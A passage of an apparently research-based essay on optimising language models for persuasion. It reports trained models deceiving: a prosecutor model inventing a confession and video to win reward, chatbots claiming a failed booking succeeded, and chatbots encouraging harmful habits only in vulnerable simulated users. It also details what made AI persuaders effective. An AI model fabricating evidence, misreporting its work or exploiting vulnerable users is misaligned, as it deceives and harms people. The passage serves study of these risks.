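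Evaluators can also favor style over accuracy. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that they rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. *From Lists to Emojis* found that adding less than 1% of biased data was enough to give a reward model a significant preference for particular formats.

### Familiar weaknesses

Psychologists would have suggested agreement, length and plausible detail as cues in advance. People tend to trust those who share their views, and Petty and Cacioppo's imaginary cigarette advertisement relied on a long list of reasons decades before Chatbot Arena. Confidence is another such cue, although the evidence for it here is less direct. Wen and colleagues cite earlier research in which people approved flawed answers that sounded assertive, but they did not vary confidence separately in their own experiment.

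These results support the claim that training can find persuasion heuristics without a theory of them. Nobody specified in the reading model's training that statistics impress people, and the reward did not depend on whether the statistics were real or invented. Training can also make a model use a heuristic beyond the point where it is useful. Wen and colleagues describe an earlier model, trained on votes from a question-and-answer site, that learned to write longer answers of lower quality.

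It is harder to tell whether training found any unfamiliar tactics. Researchers measured length, tone and agreement because they already suspected that these mattered, so their measurements could miss a tactic nobody had thought of. The HH-RLHF analysis provides some evidence against a strong hidden influence. Using only 23 features that people can name, Sharma and colleagues predicted 71.3% of human choices correctly, compared with about 72% for a neural network with 52 billion weights trained on the same data. If a hidden feature had strongly influenced people's choices, the network should have had a clearer advantage.

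This comparison covers only the replies in that dataset, which came from lightly optimised models. A rare but powerful kind of message would barely have changed overall accuracy. The comparison therefore makes a common hidden weakness unlikely, but it can't rule out a weakness that a stronger search might find.

### Beliefs on contested matters

The evaluators in the reading task did form beliefs, and their pay depended on being right. But the questions were about passages they had never read, so they had no existing opinion to defend. People usually bring an opinion to a conversation about abortion or immigration, and the preference data reward agreeing with it.

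A chatbot trained on approval might therefore strengthen people's existing opinions without changing their minds. Suppose half the participants in an experiment rate their agreement with a policy at 30 and the other half at 70. If the chatbot moves everyone five points further in the direction they already lean, the average stays at 50, but the gap between the groups grows from 40 points to 50. An experiment that measured only the change in the average would find no effect.

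Such a chatbot would not be exploiting people in the sense used here, because the direction of the change would depend on the user. It could have more influence over people without a settled opinion, who might accept whichever side it presented with the most convincing detail. Users who came to trust an agreeable assistant might also believe it on other subjects, as in Barnes's scenario, where people rely on an assistant for advice they can't check.

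Approval training could also improve skills that are later useful for persuasion. Voters reward long answers, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations with more factual claims tended to be more persuasive. They also found that two versions of GPT-4o differed in persuasiveness, but this doesn't show that approval was responsible, because their training could have differed in many ways.

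*Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides some evidence about political language. Training on feedback increased the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%. On a test of political neutrality, it also made vague, evasive wording about 10% more frequent and empty rhetoric about 6% more frequent, with smaller increases in unverified claims and technically true but misleading statements. These figures describe only what the model wrote, and readers may have ignored the rhetoric or found it irritating.

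Researchers could test the effect on beliefs directly by randomly assigning people to discuss a contested issue with a model from before or after approval training, without instructing either version to persuade. They would need to record each person's opinion before the discussion and again some weeks later, then analyse supporters and opponents separately.

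## Experiments that select for measured belief change

The British experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues went further than such a test, because it used people's measured beliefs to choose what a model said next. Its three studies ran from December 2024 to May 2025. 42,357 British adults took part 76,977 times, because many returned for a later study. In each conversation, a participant discussed one of 707 political positions with one of 19 language models. One position was that Britain should reach net zero carbon emissions by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. Each rating of agreement averaged three answers: how much the participant supported the position, whether it was a bad idea, and whether it would have good consequences.

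### How the search chose its replies

The first study supplied the training data. From each of its 56,283 usable conversations, the researchers made a series of partial conversations, all starting at the beginning and ending after the first turn, the second, and so on. They then trained a copy of GPT-4o to predict from each partial conversation how persuasive the whole conversation would be. They also trained it to predict whether the participant had given the latest message a thumbs-up, what the participant would write next, and how they would rate the conversation afterwards. These extra tasks were meant to stop it from memorising chance patterns in the data. This method produced many more training examples but no more measurements of belief, because all the partial versions of a conversation shared the result measured at its end.

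The reward model chose each reply from 12 candidates in the second study and from 20 in the third. Other participants, picked at random, talked to the same persuading model without this selection.

The experiment used a learned predictor for selection and did not train the persuading model on people's beliefs with a policy gradient. This is a weaker search than reinforcement learning, so a very rare exploit would have stayed rare.

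### What selection added

The table shows how far each model moved people's ratings, in percentage points, compared with a control group.

| Model | Candidates per turn | Without selection | With selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, small version | 12 | 5.93 | 8.97 |
| Llama 3.1, large version | 12 | 7.64 | 9.76 |
| GPT-3.5 | 12 | 8.38 | 8.09 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 12 | 8.55 | 8.40 |
| GPT-4.5 | 12 | 11.44 | 11.50 |
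| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 20 | 8.62 | 8.89 |
| Grok-3 | 20 | 9.05 | 9.66 |
| GPT-4.5 | 20 | 10.51 | 11.78 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 20 | 11.76 | 12.74 |

Selection raised the persuasiveness of the two open-source Llama models by an average of 2.32 points, from 7.3. It made the small one about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger commercial model.

For the commercial models, the average gain across the second and third studies was only 0.63 points. The second study found no gain (−0.08) and the third found 0.80. These results are compatible, because the second study's 95% confidence interval, a range of plausible values for the true effect, ran from −1.05 to 0.88, which includes 0.80. The third study selected from 20 candidates rather than 12, but this explains little of the difference, since the best of 20 should beat the average by only about 15% more than the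 best of 12 does.

The researchers also trained the Llama models to imitate successful conversations. They selected the quarter of conversations after which people's opinions had moved furthest beyond what was expected from their earlier opinions and backgrounds, and trained the models on 9,270 of these. This added 0.26 points, which was not significant.

Noise may explain why imitation did so little, since a list of the biggest changes consists mostly of lucky conversations. Suppose again that the true effects of conversations have a standard deviation of two points and that individual listeners vary by 20. The top quarter of results lies 1.27 standard deviations above the average, so the conversations in it are truly better by only

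1.27 × 2² / √(2² + 20²) ≈ 0.25 points

A model that copied them perfectly would gain about that much. The assumed spreads are illustrative, so the close match with 0.26 is partly luck. But the same problem would arise with any realistic figures. The reward model had an advantage because it learned from weak conversations as well as strong ones and could average out some of the noise.

Other changes to the persuader had effects of a similar size to selection, or larger.

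| Change | Effect on persuasion |
|---|---|
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.50 |
| Selection by the reward model, open-source models | +2.32 |
| Instruction to supply facts and evidence, instead of only to be persuasive | +2.29 |
| Ten times as much computing in a model's initial training | +1.59 |
| Selection by the reward model, commercial models | +0.63 |
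| Personalisation | +0.43 |
| Imitating successful conversations | +0.26 (not significant) |

The biggest difference in the table came from a commercial update to GPT-4o. The researchers attribute it to training that OpenAI did after the model's initial training, but they could not see what that training involved. The update increased GPT-4o's persuasiveness more than adding a reward model built to predict persuasion did.

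Personalisation added less than one point on average with each of the three methods the researchers tried. They put a participant's initial rating and reasons into the model's instructions, trained models on conversations that included personal details, and gave those details to the reward model. If people had very different weak points, a persuader who knew a listener's age, politics and reasons should have gained more. The researchers take the result as a sign that people respond to the same messages in fairly similar ways. An exploit that works on almost anyone would require such similarity, but the similarity would also appear if good evidence moved most people a little. The small gain could also mean that the models used the personal details badly.

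The researchers also estimated what a persuader could achieve with the most effective settings. They repeatedly trained a program on part of the data and used it to predict persuasion in the rest, based on the model, training, instructions and personalisation. The 500 conversations ranked highest by these predictions moved people by 15.9 points on average, compared with 9.4 for all conversations. Among people who initially disagreed with the position, the figures were 26.1 and 15.2. This is a large effect for a conversation of about nine minutes, and it came from combining influences that the researchers had chosen in advance.

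### What the reward model preferred

Selection raised the number of fact-checkable claims in the Llama models' conversations by 1.15. If each extra claim added 0.30 points, as the comparison between instructions implied, the increase accounts for only about 0.35 of the 2.32-point gain. Each claim could add more for models that make few of them, but it would have to add nearly seven times as much to explain the whole gain.

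Most of the gain therefore came from some other feature of the selected replies. One clue is that selection raised participants' ratings of how much they had learned by 3.28 points out of 100. Perhaps the reward model gave higher scores to claims that were more relevant to the participant's last message, or to arguments that were easier to follow. Both would be ordinary improvements in arguing. But some of the gain could also come from a tactic that nobody has described, and outsiders can't look for one because the conversations are private.

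Across the whole experiment, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness much better. Differences in information density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between conditions, and for 75% among commercial models. The models made an average of 22.5 claims in the 500 top-ranked conversations, compared with 5.6 overall. At 0.30 points each, the additional claims would explain about five of the 6.5 extra points.

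### Persuasion and accuracy

To check the claims, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o that could search the web. It rated each of 466,769 claims for accuracy from 0 to 100. On a sample of 198 messages, its ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with the average ratings of two professional fact-checkers. The researchers counted claims that scored above 50 as accurate, and 81% of claims did.

Many changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. For the Llama models, selection lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 12.5 percentage points less accurate than the older version. When the researchers instructed the March version to supply facts and evidence, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, and 62% of them were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the 500 top-ranked conversations,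 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%.

A likely reason is that a model that has to produce 25 claims in a few minutes runs out of ones it knows well and turns to ones it knows less well. The reward model's training did not discourage this, because its predictions did not depend on whether claims were true, just as the reward did not in the courtroom game with simulated jurors.

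However, models can become more persuasive without becoming less accurate. Selection didn't significantly change the commercial models' accuracy. Imitation training raised the Llama models' share of accurate claims by 4.89 points without making them less persuasive. Among open-source models that the researchers had trained for conversation in the same way, the larger ones were more persuasive and more accurate.

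It is also unclear whether false claims are more persuasive. The large Llama model was 0.73 points less persuasive when instructed to fabricate, but this difference was not significant, and the instruction barely changed the model's accuracy. In comparisons between conditions in the third study, each additional claim was associated with 0.31 points more persuasion, but the estimate was 0.30 points lower for inaccurate claims, so they seemed to add almost nothing.

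### Contests with expert persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with people who were skilled at persuasion and had a financial stake in the result. The AI systems were commercial models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, instructed to persuade by supplying information. The researchers did not train the models to persuade or use a reward model to select their replies. The results therefore show how persuasive models can be with ordinary commercial training and a good instruction, without any search for messages that change people's beliefs.

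Listeners rated a political position before and after typing messages to a persuader. They were not told whether the persuader was a person or an AI. The table shows each group's effect compared with a control conversation, and how much larger the AI's effect was than that group's.

| Human persuaders | Effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 132 online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 of the best performers from a tournament of 1,154 online workers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
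| 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, all semifinalists or better in major international competitions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of these debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters chose the positions they expected to argue best, spent an average of eight paid hours on research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, they spent another eight hours with a tool that let them talk to the AI, read its instructions, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the listener, and compare their messages with what the AI would have written. Afterwards they made 54% more claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only about one point, which was not statistically significant. The AI's lead over the debaters fell from 6.0 points before coaching to 4.1 after, using the same comparison both times.

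No individual did better than the AI's average of 13.9 points. The highest estimate among the online workers and debaters was 9.9 points, for a coached debater.

Among listeners who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to people from the various human groups. That is an impressive result, but we would expect a weakness that almost everyone shares to change far more minds.

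The researchers then tested a version of the AI that had to write messages about as long as the debaters' and wait about as long before sending them. The AI's replies normally averaged 294 words and arrived in less than a second, while the debaters had written 54 words at a time and taken about a minute and a half. The constraints cut the AI's effect by 4.2 points and put it level with the coached debaters, with a difference of 0.0 (95% interval from −1.7 to 1.6).

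The constraint changed length and speed together, so the result doesn't show which mattered more. But it does make it less likely that the AI's lead came from a particular phrase or short rhetorical trick, because the AI could have used the same trick in 50 words.

The format may also have handicapped the humans. They could not paste in prepared text or start typing before the listener had replied, and canvassers usually work face to face. Listeners did not already know any of the persuaders, so the results provide little evidence about how an AI would compare with a friend or a trusted doctor.

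### Information or the look of it

Both experiments suggest that the AI succeeded mainly because of how much information it gave. In the 2026 contests, the unconstrained AI made about 37 claims per conversation and the constrained version about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims (on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling counts the same) accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness and predicted it better than the number of words did. When the AI had to write short messages, listeners' ratings of how much they had learned and how strong the arguments were each fell by about 11.8 points, while their ratings of how well the AI understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by only six or seven.

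Claims may persuade because people weigh the information or because they take the length of the list as a cue. This evidence still fits both accounts, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't separate them. They also suggest a third account, in which more claims give a listener more chances to hear the one that matters to them.

The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether listeners thought the persuader had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, which conflicts with the result from the third British study. Equal effects for true and false claims show that people didn't check them, which is understandable in a 14-minute conversation. They don't show that people responded only to the number of claims, because someone who believes a false statistic and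 reasons sensibly from it has still responded to its content.

Two comparisons suggest that making more claims does not by itself make a model much more persuasive. In the British experiment, when neither model was instructed to supply facts, Grok-3 made about ten more claims per conversation than the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. At 0.30 points per claim, it should have been about three points more persuasive, but the difference was 0.49 points and not significant. When both had the instruction, Grok-3 made about 24 more claims but was only about 1.4 points more persuasive. Its claims were less accurate than GPT-4o's, and without the instruction, participants did not report learning significantly more from it.

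The other comparison is between the coached debaters and the constrained AI. The debaters made 54% more claims after coaching, an increase of about 1.6, so they must have made about 4.6 per conversation. The constrained AI made more than twice as many and was no more persuasive. The debaters may have said more in each claim, or made up the difference in some other way. Because the two differ in many other respects, making more claims could still have some effect of its own.

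A confident tone does not seem to explain the AI's lead. In the contests, the AI used fewer emphatic words, such as "absolutely", than the human persuaders did, although it also hedged less. Adjusting for these differences did not reduce its advantage. The AI's lead was somewhat larger among listeners who knew less about the issue (7.0 points, versus 5.4 for those who knew more). This fits both accounts, because people who know little have more to learn and are also less able to judge what they hear.

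The content of the claims probably matters more than their number, with listeners mostly trusting that the claims are true. This trust is itself a persuasion heuristic, and it is less reliable when the speaker is a language model.

An experiment could test this more directly by keeping the number of claims fixed and varying their relevance. If irrelevant facts about housing persuaded people nearly as well as relevant ones, the number of claims would be acting as a cue. Another experiment could add trivial claims to a strong argument and measure whether it became more persuasive. A reward model can also learn to predict the effect of padding, so these results would help show what a stronger search would produce.

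### How much remains later

A month after the first British study, the researchers asked participants about the same positions again. The effect of a conversation with GPT-4o had fallen from 8.80 points to 3.17 (36% of the original effect) in one set of conversations, and from 8.99 to 3.75 (42%) in the other.

The follow-up to the first set also included people who had only read a 200-word message by GPT-4o. The message initially moved them by 6.05 points, of which 3.00 remained after a month. Conversation's advantage over the message therefore shrank from 2.94 points to about 0.1. The one-month estimate for the message is imprecise (95% interval 1.5 to 4.5), so conversation may have kept a small advantage. But much of its extra effect seems to have been temporary, as the theories from the 1980s would predict if that effect came from cues or from the social pressure of an exchange.

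In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues questioned listeners from the contests again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

The AI had kept 14% of its effect and the humans 5%. This is weak evidence against the idea that the AI overwhelmed people with more claims than they could think about, because opinions formed with little thought should fade faster. It is weak because the interval for the human persuaders runs from −1.1 to 1.9 points, and at the upper end they would have kept a larger share than the AI did.

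Neither follow-up covered conversations in which a reward model selected the replies, so it is unknown how much of the extra 2.32 points would last. A reward model trained on ratings from a month later might also select different replies. Fading would matter less for a persuader that people return to often, as Barnes argued, but neither experiment tested whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

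### Beyond stated opinions

Nearly all of these results concern what people said they believed, and some participants may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. This can't explain the whole effect, because some of it lasted for months and people would have little reason to keep up the pretence that long. But the lasting part was small, so politeness could still have contributed to the immediate shifts.

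The last of the 2026 contests measured an action, donating to charity. Each listener talked to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children, then received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to that charity. The AI had instructions to explain with concrete facts what a donation would achieve. Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. The AI's lead came partly from persuading more people to give something (six percentage points more than the canvassers) and partly from larger gifts among those who gave.

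Giving away part of an unexpected pound costs very little, so the result may not carry over to larger donations or to voting. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave the listeners another £1, and neither the AI nor the canvassers still had a detectable effect on how much of it the listeners donated. Earlier work from the same group found that an AI's effects on attitudes and on actions can be unrelated, and that conversations full of information were less effective at getting people to take political action. These findings give some support to the earlier objection to using stated beliefs as a reward.

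The participants were also paid volunteers from an online recruitment site. In the British experiment, reweighting the sample to match the country's population by age, sex and education did not meaningfully change the results on model size. People who would never agree to such a conversation might still respond differently. That difference would affect the absolute size of the effects more than the comparison between selected and unselected replies, since the people who received each kind came from the same site.

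Holding people's attention is probably the greater obstacle outside an experiment. Participants in the British experiment could collect their fee after two turns but stayed for seven on average, so the conversations clearly interested them somewhat. But they had also set the time aside and expected to be paid. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that long, information-dense conversations were the most persuasive but may also be the hardest to get people to have voluntarily. Their reward model chose the replies it predicted would most persuade people who had already agreed to talk. A persuader in ordinary use would also have to keep people from leaving, and the replies that do this best might contain fewer facts.

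## Training against simulated listeners

A simulated listener never leaves early and doesn't have to be paid, while a ten-minute chat with a person costs about $3.33 at the wages assumed earlier. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues ran their listener on two graphics processors and trained the persuader on four more. With a simulated listener, the number of practice conversations depends only on how long the machines run, so developers can train a persuader's weights instead of choosing among its replies as the British experiment did.

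A simulated listener also makes each conversation more informative, because researchers can put it back exactly as it was. A common version of the policy gradient, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model try several messages in the same situation and compares each with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation

If four openings raise the same simulated juror's belief in guilt by 10, 20, 20 and 30 points, training makes the 30-point opening more likely and the 10-point opening less likely. This comparison is harder with people, because different people start with different opinions and one person can't hear each opening afresh. The earlier estimate that a human conversation supplies about 0.007 bits assumed that responses to the same message vary by 20 points. If a simulated listener's responses varied by only two points,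 the same calculation would give half a bit, about 70 times as much.

Some experiments would also be wrong to run on people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots that ended up encouraging simulated users to take drugs. They mention both cost and ethics as reasons for not using real people.

The drawback is that training rewards whatever moves the stand-in. Write R for the belief change that a message would produce in people, and D for the amount by which the simulated listener overstates it. The policy gradient becomes

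∇J = E[R × ∇log p] + E[D × ∇log p]

The R term makes messages more common if they are persuasive, while the D term does so if the simulated listener overrates them. Training uses only their sum, so a rising score doesn't show which term caused the increase. To find out, researchers have to test the messages on people or, less conclusively, on a different model.

### A prosecutor and a model juror

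For the courtroom game described earlier, Wei and colleagues used 1,221 trials from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, with records from 1674 to 1913. Each trial had a fixed list of evidence. The prosecutor was a small model (Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-8B) instructed to reveal evidence strategically but honestly. The juror, a larger model, was given the charge but received evidence only through the prosecutor. Each game lasted three messages. The prosecutor received a reward for shifting the juror's belief, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. The researchers trained on 1,121 trials and tested on the other 100.

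The stubborn juror started out 10% sure of guilt. Before training, Qwen3-4B moved it by 0.49 and Qwen3-8B by 0.37. After 100 training steps, each prosecutor moved it by an average of 0.86, leaving it about 96% sure of guilt on average, so it can hardly have been distinguishing strong cases from weak ones.

Fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six. The models lied more when the juror was harder to persuade. Qwen3-4B gave false information in nearly every game after training against the stubborn juror, and in 73% of games after training against the neutral one. The lying also carried over to tasks outside the training, in which the models played an estate agent trying to arrange a viewing and a nutritionist advising a patient.

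In one trial, the prosecution accused two men of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. After the first message, the juror put the probability of guilt at 0.45 and complained that there was no eyewitness or confession. The trained prosecutor then produced a handwritten confession and a surveillance video from a public house. Neither was in the evidence, and the court's records end decades before surveillance video existed.

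The juror's instructions explain much of this behaviour. The juror was told that the prosecutor might reveal only part of the evidence, but that whatever the prosecutor revealed was always true. This matches the economic theory behind the game, in which a persuader selects information but doesn't forge it. The stubborn juror was also told to discount rhetoric and require decisive, corroborated proof. A prosecutor with a weak case therefore has an obvious reason to invent evidence, because the juror will doubt arguments but never evidence.

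Bayes' rule, the formula for ideal probabilistic reasoning, shows how much depends on this trust. Suppose that a written confession turns up in half of the cases where the defendant is guilty and in 0.5% of the cases where he is innocent. For a juror who starts at 10%, a confession raises the probability of guilt to about 92%. Now suppose the juror allows for a probability f that a prosecutor without a confession will invent one. The odds of guilt after hearing about a confession are

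odds = (1/9) × (0.5 + 0.5f) / (0.005 + 0.995f)

The probability of guilt rises only to 37% if f is 10%, and to 14% if f is 50%. The same lie therefore earns 82 points from a juror who trusts all evidence and four points from a very wary one. The trained prosecutors found a reliable way to change beliefs regardless of the truth, but the juror's instructions had largely created the weakness they used.

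### What the reward favoured

Wei and colleagues also measured which tactics were associated with larger shifts in belief. They analysed 8,800 games, including some in which the prosecutor had to use only one of 42 named persuasion strategies. For each strategy, they measured how its presence related to the juror's final belief, after subtracting the average effects of the trial, the model and the instructions. Without this adjustment, a strategy that prosecutors used mainly in strong cases would look persuasive even if it had no effect.

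The strategies most closely associated with a higher belief in guilt included misrepresenting evidence, inventing it and telling the juror what to believe. Logical argument and anchoring (using an early piece of information as a reference point) also did well, so honest persuasion could earn high rewards too.

These are only correlations, and a forceful message may use several tactics at once. The true effect of fabrication could also be larger than it looks, because a prosecutor may be more likely to invent evidence when the juror remains unconvinced. The analysis could only detect strategies that somebody had already named, which is a more serious limitation for anyone looking for unfamiliar exploits.

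The model that played the juror also identified the strategies. Human reviewers agreed with 95% of its verdicts on forbidden tactics in 30 games, but they were checking its answers, which may have influenced them. The games came only from untrained models and models the researchers had penalised for misconduct. They included none from the prosecutors that fabricated most.

### Lies, mistakes and penalties

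A model can state a falsehood because it has mistaken something it made up for evidence. To test for this, Wei and colleagues collected 100 fabricated claims from each of three stages of training and asked the models whether each claim was true of the case. They asked either outside the trial, with the evidence shown, or during it, when a judge interrupted and demanded a truthful answer.

Fabrications from later in training were easier to recognise, but later models were worse at recognising fabrications among the same claims. Models also made more mistakes in the middle of a trial. The researchers conclude that fabrication comes from both deception and hallucination, in which the model fails to notice that a claim has no support. Answers during a trial are weak evidence for hallucination, since a model trained to win convictions might also lie to the judge. Mistakes outside the trial are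 stronger evidence because the model had no juror to persuade.

Additional training made the models almost perfect at identifying fabricated claims, but they used about as many forbidden tactics as before. Listing the forbidden tactics in the prosecutor's instructions and training on honest examples both helped at first, but most of the improvement disappeared once the models were trained for belief shift again.

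Changing the reward worked better. The researchers listed 11 forbidden tactics and subtracted 0.3 for each one that appeared in a game, so using three would cancel the reward for moving a stubborn juror from 0.1 to certainty. The table shows the changes after 200 steps, with Qwen3-4B first and Qwen3-8B second.

| Training | Fall in forbidden tactics per game | Increase in belief shift |
|---|---|---|
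| Penalty | 56.7%, 55.3% | 27.3%, 26.0% |
| Penalty, after honest examples from GPT-5.4-mini | 72.1%, 60.5% | 31.0%, 48.5% |

Training without penalties had increased the belief shift by about 76% and 132%, though it started from different instructions. Much of the gain in the simulation therefore seems to have depended on the forbidden tactics, but a substantial part did not.

The penalty reduced coercion more than it reduced distortion of the facts, possibly because it applied only once per game to each kind of tactic. After one invented claim, the prosecutor could add five more without further penalty. The same auditor also set the penalty and measured the improvement, so the models may have learned misconduct that the auditor failed to detect.

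### Manipulating a small minority

Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot to win approval from simulated users, but those users also had beliefs and plans that the chatbot could influence. The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that also played most of the users. Training reinforced replies that earned a thumbs-up and discouraged those that earned a thumbs-down.

In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip with a tool that failed, but the user couldn't see the failure. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to question whether the trip was a good idea. In another setting, users asked whether they should try something harmful, such as smoking. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more simulated users went ahead. The researchers acknowledge that this setting is unrealistic,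 because users who took the harmful action always had a good experience and then gave better ratings.

In conversations that resembled therapy, only 2% of the users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging harmful habits, yet it learned to encourage those users' habits while giving the others sensible advice. As the policy gradient derivation shows, the probability of a reply depends on what the model has already read, so training can make encouragement more likely after one kind of user profile and less likely after another. A tactic that works on 2% of users is also easier to find than the one-in-a-million messages discussed earlier, because the chatbot would meet about 200 such users in 10,000 conversations.

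An exploit that works only on a few vulnerable users would be harder to detect than one that works on nearly everyone. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained chatbot's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxic language didn't differ from the original model's.

However, the researchers built the vulnerability into their simulated users. They wrote profiles implying that some were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and had those users reward bad advice. The result held even without the hints about gullibility, so the chatbot could use other differences between the groups. The experiment shows that a chatbot can learn through training which users have a weakness, but not how many real people have one. Williams and colleagues argue that their concern is justified if even a small minority of users would reward harmful replies, which is plausible. In the British experiment,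 where nobody had designed the listeners to differ so sharply, personalisation added less than half a point.

Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Adding safety data helped little, even when it made up three-quarters of the training data. The researchers also had another model remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking task, this stopped the chatbot from lying about the reservation, but it learned to talk users out of travelling instead, because it still had an incentive to avoid an unwelcome admission.

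### Changing the listener

In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You trained a small model to argue for a claim over one or more rounds. They trained one version with GRPO and another with an older policy-gradient method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The listener chose a position from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). The persuader also became more persuasive to two models it had not trained against. The table shows the average change in the listener's position over three rounds.

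| Listener | Before training | After PPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, used in training | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.34 | 1.67 | 1.58 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.87 |

With PPO, the improvement was larger for Mistral (0.33) than for the listener used in training (0.17). But the choice of listener mattered much more than the training did. Before training, the persuader moved Mistral more than six times as far as it moved Llama.

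On a scale from 0 to 100, those two shifts would be about 22 and 3.5 points. The average conversation in the British experiment moved people by 9.4 points. This comparison shows that the size of an effect on one simulated listener is a poor guide to its size in people, but we can't tell from it which listener responds more like a person, because the persuaders and topics were different.

Researchers can also train against several kinds of listener at once, hoping that the listeners' errors will partly cancel out. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues had model jurors follow several rules for updating beliefs, from ideal reasoning to the over- and under-reaction described earlier. Persuaders trained against this mixture changed beliefs by 2.5% to 12% more than persuaders trained only against ideal reasoners, even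 when the listener was GPT-5-mini. Examples suggest they learned to explain causes, anticipate objections and handle weak evidence more carefully, all of which could plausibly help persuade people.

Such listeners only approximate the rules they are supposed to follow. Even after special training, three small models missed the correct belief by an average of 17 to 23 percentage points on unfamiliar versions of the rules. Larger models followed the rules better from instructions alone but still had some biases. They convicted more often when the evidence against the defendant came first, even when instructed to use Bayes' rule, under which the order shouldn't matter. People often give too much weight to early impressions too, so a persuader that learned to open with its best evidence might have learned a tactic that also works on people. But if the bias is stronger in models, the persuader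 would learn to rely on it too heavily.

### Comparisons with people

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small models write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Simulated audiences of 20 personas, all played by GPT-4o-mini, compared two versions of each text. The researchers then trained each model to imitate the version that most of the audience preferred. In a variant, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. They tested one of the trained models on people.

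In the human test, people compared each of the variant's sales pitches with one from the original model and said which would make them more likely to buy the product. They chose the variant's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, while the simulated audience had chosen it 55.9% of the time. If the comparisons were independent, the 95% interval for people is about 53% to 59%, so at least half of the simulated advantage probably carried over to people.

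This is good evidence that optimising for a simulated audience can produce text that real people prefer. But it covers one model on one task, and preferring a sales pitch is different from changing a belief. The other model had gained only about half a percentage point from the same training, which would leave little to transfer.

The people's preference also can't have come mainly from outright deception. According to an automated check, the share of the model's pitches containing misrepresentation rose from 2.28% to 2.60%. Even if every additional misleading pitch had turned a certain loss into a win, this would add only about a third of a percentage point to the win rate. The check may have missed vaguer exaggeration, such as "high-quality materials". Some of the gain could also reflect better writing.

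The increases in deception elsewhere were also small in absolute terms. The largest relative increase was a 189% rise in disinformation in one model's social media posts, from 1.7% of posts to 4.8%. Harmful content increased in nine of ten comparisons, but optimising for an audience doesn't always make a model less truthful. The other model's posts became more popular while their rate of disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5%.

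Other comparisons give mixed evidence on how well models stand in for people. El and Zou cite a 2024 study by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, in which GPT-4 predicted the results of 70 survey experiments with more than 105,000 participants. Its predictions of 476 effects correlated with the actual effects at 0.85. But Cheng and You cite research by Durmus and colleagues, who found that models' ratings of persuasiveness did not match human judgements well.

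These findings are compatible, because a model could predict well which experiments have large effects without being able to tell which of two similar arguments is more persuasive. Training a persuader depends on the second skill. Training against a simulated listener also carries a risk of over-optimisation that was absent from the survey experiments, since nobody had designed them to get high predictions from GPT-4.

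Cheng and You also asked 45 people to review 149 simulated conversations. The reviewers generally found that the listener had changed its mind in a reasonable direction and by a reasonable amount. Cheng and You did not measure whether the arguments changed the reviewers' own beliefs.

*Using Cognitive Models* used verdicts from 56,623 Old Bailey cases to estimate how much weight each of 446 court sessions gave to prior belief and to new evidence. Stronger models that received these estimates matched the real verdicts about 4.7% to 9.1% more often than models that received a written persona instead. This suggests that the estimates help models imitate human decisions. It doesn't test whether a model's answers change for the same reasons as a person's beliefs, because the records include the verdict but not what the jurors believed after each piece of evidence.

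### Why fabrication paid in the simulated court

In the British experiment, by contrast, telling a model to fabricate did not make it more persuasive. This may be partly because the model jurors, unlike the British participants, were promised that all evidence was true. But people in the later contests with expert persuaders hardly noticed which speakers made inaccurate claims, so in practice they may have been nearly as trusting as the model jurors.

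The subject of the conversation probably matters too. A confession can almost settle whether someone committed a theft, but an invented statistic about housing rarely settles whether a policy is good. The prosecutor also had a short list of evidence and could easily run out of strong points. A model arguing about politics can draw on a huge number of true facts, so it gains less from making things up.

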